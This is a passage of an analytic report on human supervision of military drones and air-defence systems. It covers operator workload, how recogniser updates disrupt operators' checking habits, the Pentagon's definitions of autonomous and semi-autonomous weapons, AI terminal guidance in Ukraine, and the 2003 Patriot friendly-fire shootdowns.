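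Combat can change both how much attention each drone needs and how long it can operate alone. If each needs 40 seconds of attention and can operate alone for only 40, one person can direct two. Barnes and colleagues warn that such measurements help only when the demands on a person's attention are predictable, which they often are not in combat. Even with the earlier figures, if all six drones find a vehicle at once, the last waits 100 seconds for the pilot's attention.

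Swarms have the most machines per operator. In a DARPA field exercise in 2021, one operator supervised more than 100 small ground and air robots, though the operator's estimated workload passed the threshold for overload at times. An operator can manage that many machines by giving orders to groups, such as "surround this building", and letting the software divide up the work. This does not show that one person could also judge 100 separate targets.

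Another approach is to put a supervising program between the person and the machines. Barnes and colleagues describe RoboLeader, which monitors several vehicles and suggests plan changes to one operator. In recent simulations, the operator oversaw an uncrewed ground vehicle, a drone and a crewed vehicle while also watching for threats in every direction. Gaming experience and spatial ability affected how well people worked with RoboLeader, so a number of drones that is safe for one pilot may be too many for another.

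### The update problem

People who work with a machine for long enough learn where it goes wrong, which is often more useful than knowing its error rate. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested how much a team's performance can suffer when an update changes where the machine goes wrong, in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*.

In one experiment, online workers sorted objects as defective or not defective, with advice from a program called Marvin. Workers earned four cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 for accepting wrong advice. They could also pay for a guaranteed correct answer, in which case they broke even. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting all its advice earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To make money, workers had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

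After 75 of the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some workers, the new errors were a subset of the old ones, such as only the small blue squares, and the team did better. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right, and the team did worse than it would have without the update. Marvin's advice had become more valuable, since accepting all of it would now have earned a cent per round, but the workers were still checking the wrong objects.

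The same thing could happen to a drone's operator, as in this invented example. The recogniser labels 1,000 objects, 200 near trees and 800 in open fields. The operator has learned that the recogniser makes most of its mistakes near trees, so the operator checks those 200 labels, corrects every error among them and accepts the other 800 without checking them.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
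| Wrong labels near trees (checked) | 95 | 10 |
| Wrong labels in open fields (accepted) | 5 | 40 |
| Accuracy of the recogniser alone | 90% | 95% |
| Errors left after the operator's checks | 5 | 40 |

The update halves the recogniser's errors, but the team's errors rise from five to 40. Truthfully telling the operator that accuracy has improved to 95% would probably make matters worse. Even an operator who knew exactly where the errors had moved would have to check 800 labels instead of 200, and would still miss the ten errors near trees.

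Bansal and colleagues propose measuring an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. If the new version's 40 errors in open fields include the five the old version made there, and the old version also made all ten of its errors near trees, the new version keeps 865 of the old version's 900 correct labels, a score of 96%. Despite this high score, all 35 newly wrong labels are in the fields, where nobody is checking.

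Ordinary retraining can do far worse on this measure. The researchers trained programs to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Every program performed better overall after the second training, but kept only 40% to 76% of the old version's correct answers. A program trained on only 200 examples is crude, so updates to a mature system may well be less disruptive.

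Later work suggests that people often don't notice updates. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) asked online participants to match historical photographs with the help of one of two face-recognition models, which the researchers switched at random between eight trials. They also followed ten regular users of a photo-identification website for two weeks. They found that people had difficulty noticing when the model changed and developed conflicting theories about what had changed. According to a summary of earlier research in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), users often keep trusting a system even after an update makes it worse.

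These were all civilian tasks, and pilots have more training and better reasons to pay attention. But the Air Force may face larger software changes than a retrained recogniser. Military Times reports that the service picked three companies for the first rounds of competition to supply the drones' autonomy software, and that it may license programs from any of six companies over the next six years. A government-owned design standard lets the Air Force move software between aircraft, so it doesn't have to depend on one supplier. But a pilot could train with one company's software and then find another's in the same drone.

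### Remedies and how far anyone has tested them

Developers can train the new version to stay correct where the old one was correct. Bansal and colleagues do this by adding an extra penalty for errors on those examples. With a penalty weight of two, such an error counts three times as much as any other. In their civilian datasets, developers could make the first gains in compatibility without losing much accuracy, but reaching high compatibility could reduce accuracy a good deal.

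Another version of this remedy tailors the update to each person. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by around 20% on average, and by up to 300% for certain users. For armed drones, this could mean a different recogniser for every pilot, each of which would need testing.

Simple notices are easier to provide. *Assessing Policy Updates* cites evidence that telling users about an update can help repair trust after failures, but a notice alone does not show an operator how the update has changed where the system makes errors.

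The Defense Science Board's proposed training history, which people would read like a soldier's service record, could fill that gap if it listed the right things. In the invented case, the most useful page would show the 35 objects in open fields that the old version labelled correctly and the new one does not. A pilot could review them in a few minutes. The Board offered the idea as an analogy and reported no trial of it. Such a page could also include only errors that testers had already found.

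The Board's other suggestion, joint rehearsal, has some indirect support. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the team's performance dropped after the update and then stabilised as workers learned the new pattern of errors. Nurkin and Siegel recommend repeated experiments in which people look for the conditions in which their machines fail. However, Marvin's errors depended on two or three visible features, and workers learned the result of each decision immediately. A recogniser's errors may follow no pattern that a person can see, and a pilot may never find out what a missile hit. Rehearsals should therefore use targets whose identity the instructors know, and crews need to rehearse again after every significant update.

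Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that people should act as "handlers" of opaque military AI, much as soldiers handle combat dogs. A dog handler cannot explain what happens in the dog's brain, but has trained with the dog long enough to sense when it is likely to misbehave. Under Wood's proposal, handlers would take part in the system's training, study its data and try to trick it into failing. In the field, they would refuse to use it where it was too dangerous. Afterwards, they would help technicians find faults and have a say in retraining. Each handler would be responsible for what the system did.

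The proposal's best feature is that handlers would be present when the machine changes, so an update would not surprise them. Wood calls it a sketch and reports no trial. The proposal also depends heavily on intuition, which may work less well for a recogniser than for a dog. People have lived with dogs for thousands of years and can see when one is frightened, but a drone's behaviour may not reveal that its software identifies vehicles partly by the soil beneath them.

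Wood acknowledges other differences, including that one fault in networked software can spread across many aircraft. Scale is also a problem. A few handlers could attend the training of one recogniser, but ExecutiveGov reports that the Air Force wants 500 drones by 2032. Most of their pilots would get the software from people they had never met.

### Is "teammate" the right word?

Lyons and colleagues defend the word "team" by comparing an autopilot with a drone wingman. A pilot sets the autopilot's altitude much as someone picks a floor in a lift, but would recoil at taking a drone instead of a trusted wingman on a dangerous mission. In their view, people deal with machines like the drone through social habits that evolved for hunting and fighting in groups. Designers can get smoother cooperation by drawing on those habits than by treating the machine as a set of controls.

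Wood also wants people to see these systems as collaborators, while leaving open whether they are really agents. The aim is to make people cautious, since someone who thinks of a drone as a hammer may forget that it can behave unexpectedly.

The philosophers Katie Evans and Scott Robbins and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in 2023 that collaboration implies partners of similar standing who can act intentionally and bear moral responsibility, and that AI systems do not meet this standard. A drone that shoots at the wrong aircraft cannot explain the decision or face a court martial, as a human wingman can. Blaming "the team" in an accident report may make it harder to find out whether the pilot, the commander or the manufacturer made the mistake.

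Soldiers' attachment to their machines is another danger. Wood describes one bomb-disposal soldier who wept over a broken robot nicknamed Scooby-Doo and another who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot, even though armies buy such robots so that soldiers don't have to take those risks.

Calling a drone a teammate is useful if it leads designers to give the pilot and drone shared goals and to build a drone that the pilot can observe, predict and direct, but they could do all of that without the word. The comparison is least accurate after a software update. A human wingman returns from a week's leave with much the same habits, whereas a drone can be running different software the next morning. A pilot who thinks of the drone as a familiar colleague may be slower to check what has changed than one who thinks of it as an aircraft returning from maintenance.

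## Semi-autonomous weapons: a person selects and the machine finds and strikes

With many guided missiles, a person chooses a target and fires, and the missile then finds and hits it with no further human input. The Pentagon classes such weapons as semi-autonomous, and armed forces have used them for decades. They are easy to classify when the person has chosen one particular vehicle, but much harder when the person has only given a description, such as "tanks", and a learned recogniser works out what fits it.

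### The directive's definitions

The American rules are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its glossary defines three kinds of weapon:

- An autonomous weapon system, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon whose design gives operators "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before unacceptable damage occurs.
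- A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups", and an operator must have selected them.

A weapon that can pick its own targets fits the definitions of both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous weapon if its owners intend to use it only on targets an operator has picked. The definitions overlap because the first depends on what the weapon can do and the second on what people intend it to do.

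A "specific target group" is a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Five tanks that an observer has just watched cross a bridge are one such group. The glossary excludes general classes of targets and even a specific type, such as one model of tank, so "T-72s" do not qualify.

Within those limits, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target. The operator must decide which targets it attacks.

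### Who has to approve what

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before anyone fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. Among other things, the officials check whether the way the weapon selects targets accounts for the risk to everything that is not a target. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes also needs this review.

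The Department of Defense exempts four kinds of weapon:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which anyone intends them to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, from sudden or massed attacks, provided they strike only objects such as missiles;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by striking only objects;
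- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, which could include some forms of jamming.

Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review, and must still allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". But a programme that documents why its weapon qualifies as semi-autonomous avoids two rounds of approval by senior Pentagon officials, which gives programmes in a hurry a reason to prefer that label. Even for an autonomous weapon, the deputy secretary of defense can waive this senior-level review if the military need is urgent.

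### Three ways to hit one vehicle

Suppose an observer has spotted an armoured vehicle at the edge of a wood, and the army has three weapons that could hit it.

With a laser-guided bomb, a soldier or aircrew shines a laser at the vehicle. A sensor in the bomb's nose, called the seeker, detects the reflected light, and the bomb steers towards it, whatever the light falls on. If a school bus pulls up, the person can move the laser spot into an empty field and the bomb will follow, unless it is already too close to turn. The directive treats this as manual guidance and does not cover it.

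With a missile that locks on after launch, the operator enters the vehicle's position and fires. The missile flies there by itself, then switches on its seeker and searches a patch of ground that the Department of Defense calls the "acquisition basket". Software compares what the seeker detects with a stored description, and the missile locks on to a match and dives. The department counts the missile as semi-autonomous if operators rely on tactics that "maximize the probability" that the basket holds only the targets they selected.

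Crews may never see what the seeker has found, so they select the target through aim and timing. According to a 2025 American paper to the UN talks, quoted by Sari, operators generally fire when they expect the missile to lock on to the intended target.

The third weapon is a small drone that a pilot flies by video until it is close to the vehicle. The pilot then marks the vehicle on the screen and hands control to software, which steers the drone into it, a step called terminal guidance. On the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a Ukrainian drone that dozens of units use, the software takes over for the last 500 metres, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026).

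VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes one such strike near the village of Borysivka. A reconnaissance drone had seen signs of a Russian drone team moving into abandoned warehouses. Two Ukrainian pilots attacked with ordinary drones and lost both to jamming. A third pilot, Lipa, then flew a Bumblebee, a drone with terminal guidance. Lipa's navigator confirmed the building by comparing the video with a digital map. Lipa then locked on and flipped a switch. The Bumblebee lost its link near the ground but kept the building in view and exploded against the outer wall. Nobody knows whether it hurt any soldiers.

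| | Laser-guided bomb | Missile that locks on after launch | Drone with terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person picks | A spot to illuminate | A vehicle at a known position | An object on the screen |
| Last chance to change it | Shortly before impact | Launch, unless the missile has a data link | When the link fails or the drone is too close to turn |
| What the seeker follows | Laser light | Whatever matches the stored description | The marked object |
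| Likely mistake | A person lights up the wrong thing | It locks on to a similar vehicle nearby | It slips to a neighbouring object |
| Under the directive | Not covered | Semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous |

The drone has the most modern software of the three, but its pilot has closer control than the missile's operator. The pilot looked at the actual vehicle seconds before impact, while the missile's operator may have had only a position several minutes old. Learned software poses no special difficulty for this category as long as its job is to keep tracking a target that a person has selected.

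### Hit rates in Ukraine

Ukraine adopted terminal guidance because pilots kept losing their drones just before impact, mainly because of Russian jamming. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* reports that the Hornet, a drone that communicates through a Starlink terminal, can also lose its connection when a steep dive points its antenna away from the satellites.

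Estimates of how much the software helps are rough. According to The Christian Science Monitor, a Ukrainian official in 2024 put the hit rate for small piloted drones at 30% to 50% in most units and as low as 10% for new pilots, and predicted about 80% with AI. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that AI-guided drones were three or four times as likely to hit as remote-controlled ones. Its article drew on CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study of the software Ukrainian companies were building to recognise targets and steer drones into them.

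These numbers conflict unless the multiplier applies only to the worst cases. Tripling a 30% hit rate would give 90%, and quadrupling a 50% rate would give an impossible 200%. A new pilot who hits 10% of the time could plausibly reach 30% or 40%, and so could an experienced crew whose hit rate had dropped sharply under heavy jamming. For a good crew with a clear signal, the gain must be much smaller. Crews may also save the better drones for more valuable targets, which would make any simple comparison unreliable.

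Pilots' reports are mixed. One told Reuters (*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, 2025) that he could not have hit a target 20 kilometres away without the software. Another, in a mechanised brigade, told Euromaidan Press that the technology was "still raw" and worked poorly on vehicles driving over uneven ground. The technology has still spread. At the time of the CSIS study, Ukraine had bought about 10,000 AI-guided drones, 0.5% of its purchases, and CSIS estimated that it wanted half of its 2025 drone purchases to have such guidance. Trench Art reports that short-range drones began to receive the guidance on a large scale in 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

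A hit rate also measures only whether the drone reached what the pilot marked. Reuters described the target 20 kilometres away as "what appeared to be a Russian tank". If it was a burnt-out wreck or a lorry, the strike still counts as a hit.

### Who selects in Ukraine

Most of the evidence is that people still select the targets. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, says an operator identifies and marks a target before the software takes over. According to El HuffPost, he says that every system now in use keeps meaningful human involvement, especially in the choice of target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found in June 2025 that drones with learned software still needed an operator to identify the target, and people to retrain the model for new surroundings.

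But Ukrainian developers say their software can do more. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes the Lupynis, told NPR that such software can fly to a target, navigate or "choose a target autonomously". In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, an expert describes an operator guiding a drone to an area, where it searches for and identifies the target alone. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) reports that, according to Ukraine's defence ministry, software for long-range drones analyses live video to identify military equipment during the final approach. A developer who works for the National Guard said in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely.

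In an intermediate case, the software suggests targets to the pilot. Kuzakov and Martyshchenko (2026), of Radio Svoboda, quote someone who marvels that AI spots a target from a kilometre away and draws a square round it before the pilot has seen it. If the pilot then presses "lock", a person has selected the target in the directive's sense, but the same reasons for caution apply as when a reviewer at headquarters approves a target list.

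Some drones have reportedly selected their own targets. In July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that investigators think operators sent the drone to the general area, where it picked its own target, most likely some propane tanks. Wreckage from this and other strikes in the region contained small commercial computers but no communication antennas.

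The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was steering the drone at the end, but weaker evidence about who selected the target, because the wreckage fits two accounts. If the operators only meant the drone to find a worthwhile target in that district, the drone selected the propane tanks and was an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition. If they chose the petrol station, the software only picked an aim point on a target that people had selected, which is closer to terminal guidance.

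A drone developer claimed in June 2026 that ten Ukrainian drones had cut their links near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, switched to a "Terminator mode" and killed Russian soldiers whom no person had selected. Kyiv has not confirmed the claim, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026).

### "Tanks in this box"

Suppose an operator draws a box on a map and orders a drone to attack tanks inside it. The operator chooses the category and the recogniser picks the object, so it isn't obvious who selected the target.

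Sari finds that "select" is used in two senses. In the broad sense, it covers both the operator choosing a category and the machine finding a member of it, so even an autonomous weapon never selects entirely by itself. In the narrow sense, it covers only the machine's part. Sari prefers the broad sense because military doctrine treats selection as a long narrowing process, from the commander's guidance to the last check before firing. It is then useful to establish which of those steps people carry out and which they leave to the machine.

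Diplomats at the UN talks on autonomous weapons have been arguing for years over the difference between identifying a target and selecting one. A draft of November 2024 covered weapons that can "identify and/or select, and engage" a target. The chair removed "identify" in May 2025, on the view that selecting a target already includes identifying it. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes the resulting argument as one of the most debated issues of that September's session. By December the word was back, and the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' working draft, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target".

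One side worries that if a weapon must do all three things by itself to qualify, a government could escape the definition by having a person approve each target the machine proposes as a formality. The other worries that if doing only some of them is enough, the definition might cover homing missiles that armies have used lawfully for decades. Sari would return to "select and engage" and read "select" broadly, so that a person's nominal approval could not take a weapon out of the category.

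The American directive and the UN draft of June 2026 largely agree on how to classify a drone ordered to attack "tanks in this box". Under the draft, a weapon falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon when the people behind the attack determine the specific target or group of targets, but setting the characteristics of possible targets is not enough. The directive likewise excludes general classes from its "specific target groups". The order describes a class of object and a place to look for it, so a drone that carries it out is an autonomous weapon under both texts.

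Sari's standard example of such a weapon is the Harpy, an Israeli drone that circles over an area, searches for radar signals and attacks the source of any signal that matches its library.

A useful test in harder cases is whether a different recogniser would have led the weapon to attack something else. If the pilot has marked one vehicle and the software works properly, the quality of the recogniser affects the chance of a hit but not what the drone is trying to hit. But if the order is "tanks in this box", a drone whose recogniser confuses tractors with tanks will attack tractors, so whoever chooses the recogniser is partly choosing the targets.

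Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, does fairly well on this test. Just Security reports that operators selected the final target groups on their screens, while the drones could rank targets by computer vision and continue after losing their signal. A different recogniser might have sent a drone to another aircraft in the group, but it was unlikely to mistake something else for a bomber, because little else on a bomber base looks like one.

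### How a drone crosses the border

The invented drone can become an autonomous weapon with the same airframe, camera and missiles.

At first, the operator finds an armoured vehicle on the video and launches a missile at it. The missile, which carries the recogniser, flies for three minutes, then searches a square centred on the vehicle's last known position and attacks whatever the recogniser classifies as armoured. Suppose there are five other vehicles per square kilometre, scattered at random, and the recogniser wrongly classifies 5% of them as armoured.

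| Side of the square | Other vehicles inside, on average | Chance that there are none | Other vehicles reported as armoured, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 metres | 0.2 | 82% | 0.01 |
| 500 metres | 1.25 | 29% | 0.06 |
| 2 kilometres | 20 | Practically zero | 1 |

In the smallest square, the operator has in effect selected the target, because usually nothing else is there and even a poor recogniser will rarely attack the wrong thing. This is what the directive means by tactics that maximise the probability of having only the selected targets in the basket. The largest square contains about 20 other vehicles, and the recogniser has to choose between them and the one the operator saw.

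An operator can choose the largest search square without being reckless. An armoured vehicle driving at 20 kilometres an hour covers a kilometre in three minutes, so a missile that searches only 200 metres of ground will often find nothing. The operator widens the square to 2 kilometres to allow for that movement.

A longer search has a similar effect. If a road runs through the large square and brings in one new vehicle a minute, a weapon that can circle for 40 minutes will examine about 60 other vehicles instead of 20, and none of the extra 40 was there when the operator made the decision. At the same error rate, the weapon would misclassify three of the 60 as armoured.

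Retraining matters most when the search area is wide. Suppose an update that helps the recogniser find tanks covered in tyres also raises its false-report rate from 5% to 15%. The average number of wrongly reported vehicles rises from one to three in the 2-kilometre square, but hardly changes in the 200-metre square.

Another kind of update can make the weapon autonomous even in a small area. The missile might at first track only the vehicle the operator marked, and break off if trees hide it. Developers then add reacquisition, which lets the missile find its target again. The operator's selection still holds if the missile searches for the same vehicle, using its last known position and markings. But if it searches for any armoured vehicle, it makes a new selection, and the operator may not know.

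The Department of Defense has a rule against this kind of drift. Commanders need specific approval to modify or use a weapon in a way that takes it out of the exempt categories. But the directive sets no maximum search area or time, so a crew that widens its search from 500 metres to 2 kilometres has no obvious point at which to seek approval. Small Wars Journal makes a related criticism, that military institutions write rules for a piece of hardware and then maintain the hardware for years, whereas a software update can expand what it does within a week.

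### Semi-autonomous by doctrine alone

Some weapons can probably already select targets by themselves, and are semi-autonomous only because their users choose not to let them. Just Security gives the example of the Altius 600 and 700, drones made by the American company Anduril that can recognise and track targets and coordinate an attack as a group. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator "on the loop", who can step in, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target. Just Security concludes that both the design and the operating procedures keep a potentially autonomous weapon semi-autonomous.

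Classifying weapons this way can reasonably be defended. Armies control most dangerous equipment through orders and training, and a rifle can also shoot people its owner has no right to shoot. Users may also restrict a weapon for sound technical reasons, such as not yet trusting its recogniser. A label based on capability alone would ignore a restriction that keeps a person in charge.

But a procedure is easier to change than a machine. When jamming cuts the link and the drone could finish the mission alone, its users have a strong reason to let it, and outsiders could not see the change by looking at the aircraft. The directive's wording makes this worse because it exempts a weapon from senior review if no one intends it to operate autonomously in any mode. A programme could therefore buy a drone that is able to select targets, truthfully state that nobody means to use that ability, and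 avoid the review. It would be safer to require the review whenever the installed software can select targets, and to let the reviewers approve the weapon for semi-autonomous use only.

### New definitions or tighter ones

Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argue that no single definition is adequate. They think the Pentagon's is too broad to be useful in most debates, since it could include combat dogs and even a chatbot that picks people to target with propaganda. Read strictly, it also excludes an autonomous weapon that has temporarily broken down, because the weapon "can" do nothing at that moment.

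Lundgren and Wood's base definition covers machine-based weapon systems that, "if properly functioning", can identify, select and engage targets "without contemporaneous human input". Users then add terms to suit their purpose, such as the level of autonomy, which functions are autonomous, and whether the weapon attacks people or objects. Learning in use is another optional term. Lundgren and Wood oppose including it in the base definition because they think weapons that learn in use could hardly ever pass legal review, so including it would settle the argument about all autonomous weapons in advance. As an added term, it would identify a class of weapons that governments could ban.

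The list of functions is the most useful of these additions because it would make a change in a weapon's autonomy visible on paper. The invented missile would start as "autonomous in tracking and engaging" and become "autonomous in finding, tracking and engaging" once it searched a wide area by itself. Adding a "level *n*" is less promising because it brings back the numbered levels that the Defense Science Board wanted to abandon, and the proposal leaves users to define the levels themselves. The base definition also keeps the word "select" without settling how specific a person's choice has to be, so the dispute over the box remains.

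Just Security, by contrast, argues that the Pentagon's terms need tightening but not replacing, and that the revision under way in 2026 is a chance to do it. It infers from the directive's examples that "any armored vehicle" may be too broad to count as a specific target group. The glossary is stronger evidence for this, because it explicitly excludes general classes. The directive leaves open how long a group remains specific after someone has selected it.

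Just Security illustrates this with a swarm of drones that a brigade sends after a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. A tank moving at 20 kilometres an hour can drive almost 7 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the tanks could be anywhere in an area of about 140 square kilometres. A drone that finds a tank there has no good way to identify it as part of the original formation.

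A tighter definition could limit this by making an operator's selection lapse once the targets have had time to mix with other vehicles, unless someone looks again. The time limit would have to vary, because 20 minutes is harmless for a ship alone at sea but far too long for a lorry on a busy road. Commanders would dislike the limit, since jamming often makes a second look impossible. But if the drones search 140 square kilometres by themselves, they already count as autonomous weapons under the directive's own definitions.

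## Supervised weapons: the machine selects and a person can stop it

Armed forces use operator-supervised weapons mainly against missiles and aircraft that arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. The US Army's Patriot and the Navy's ship-based Aegis have been in service long enough to show how well operators stop them in practice.

### From a radar echo to a launch

Both systems work through the same steps. A radar detects an object and follows it, creating what operators call a track. An operator or the software then labels the track as friendly, unknown or hostile, based on its position, speed, electronic emissions and reply to a coded radio query called identification friend or foe (IFF). Equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer the query automatically. The system ranks the threats, and a launcher fires.

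*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the modes of Patriot and Aegis. In Patriot's semi-automatic engagement mode, the software picks out threatening tracks and a person must order each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires at any track that meets set parameters unless a person halts it. Aegis divides the work more finely, letting its crew separately switch on rules that send IFF queries, label tracks, clear weather clutter from the display or recommend targets. It fires without human action only in the Auto-Special setting.

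Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that protects ships from missiles at short range. Once a crew has switched it to automatic, it can detect, track and engage incoming missiles without immediate human supervision, according to Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to the British Parliament.

Three soldiers supervise Patriot from a control station. An officer and an assistant work at the consoles, and the third handles communications. They never see the aircraft they are tracking. Their screen shows icons that represent the computers' conclusions, according to MIT Technology Review. The crew can query a classification, consult battalion headquarters, take launchers off ready status or abort a missile in flight.

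In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) considers these controls inadequate. He is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. He describes automatic mode as mostly all-or-none, with few points where operators can influence the software's decisions. Its logic came from Safeguard, an early-1970s system meant to stop the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the air is more crowded and misidentification is much more likely.

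### The time budget

The time a supervisor has to decide is the detection range divided by the target's speed, minus the classification time and the interceptor's flight time. If a radar detects targets at 15 km and the interceptor flies for 15 seconds, the table gives the time left when classification takes ten seconds and when faster software does it in one.

| Target speed | Time until it arrives | Time to decide, with 10 s to classify | Time to decide, with 1 s to classify |
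|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 50 s | 25 s | 34 s |
| 500 m/s | 30 s | 5 s | 14 s |
| 600 m/s | 25 s | None | 9 s |
| 900 m/s | 17 s | None (8 s too late) | Under 1 s |

If classification takes ten seconds, removing the person does not help against the 900 m/s target, because even an immediate launch is too late. If classification takes one second, a computer can fire in time, but a person cannot make a considered decision. A longer detection range would help both. Detecting the fast target at 45 km would leave the same 25 seconds as detecting the slow one at 15 km.

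The supervisor's time to intervene also depends on when the system fires. If it launches as soon as it has classified the slow target, the supervisor loses the 25 seconds and can abort only while the missile is in flight. Waiting gives the supervisor more time but may leave the battery too little time for a second shot if the first one misses.

ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with an exemption for time-critical defences. Some such exemption is unavoidable, as the last row shows, but it means the rule would not cover the supervisors with the least time. Five seconds may also be too short to help much, since one Patriot crew in 2003 had about a minute and still shot down a friendly aircraft.

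### The Tornado and the F/A-18

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The system sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew followed the rules for self-defence and launched, killing both people aboard the Tornado.

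The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found many contributing causes. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had poor information about what else was in the air. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were based on the many types available worldwide instead of the known threat from Iraq, and the descending Tornado met them.

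If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

Afterwards, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before anything fired. This precaution failed on 2 April. In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile but found a US Navy F/A-18. The Register (2004) reported that the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk and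 died instantly.

The Army's board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought this unfair and blamed hindsight. The director had used the one control meant to guarantee a second look, but in that mode using it launched the interceptor.

CSET reports that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot. The British account of a crew that "launched the missile" fits this description, so the Tornado was probably shot down with a person in the loop. The F/A-18 was shot down with people on the loop, which means both arrangements failed within 11 days.

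### What the inquiries concluded

A Defense Science Board task force (2005) judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them caused damage or deaths. The task force also examined a third friendly-fire incident, in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

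It found three main shortfalls. The encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. Patriot, Aegis and airborne radars did not share enough information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The Army operated Patriot in a largely automatic way that suited heavy missile attacks, but this war involved 41,000 coalition flights and nine enemy ballistic missiles.

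The last point reflects the same base-rate problem that makes tank alerts unreliable where tanks are rare. Patriot shot down friendly aircraft on two of those 41,000 flights, or about 0.005%. But it made only 11 engagements, so those two were 18% of the total.

The task force called for more operator control over major actions. Its classified full report, quoted in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006), also recommended training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". The Army's inquiry criticised training based on "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited preparation. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened officers'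 ability to keep track of everything else in the air.

Hawley begins his explanation with a question from the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre, who asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very bad at this. Crews have little to do from moment to moment, and long periods without errors make them complacent. When something odd happens, they first have to work out what is going on, which uses up the time they need to decide what to do. He thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

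Hawley thinks training matters a lot, because a poorly trained crew turns an automated system into a fully automatic one in practice. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army reduced the training and experience of its Patriot crews. It made some improvements after 2003, such as teaching operators to check the system's classifications. But in 2017 he wrote that training was not much longer, that soldiers still moved on before they became proficient, and that similar incidents still occurred when tests departed from the script.

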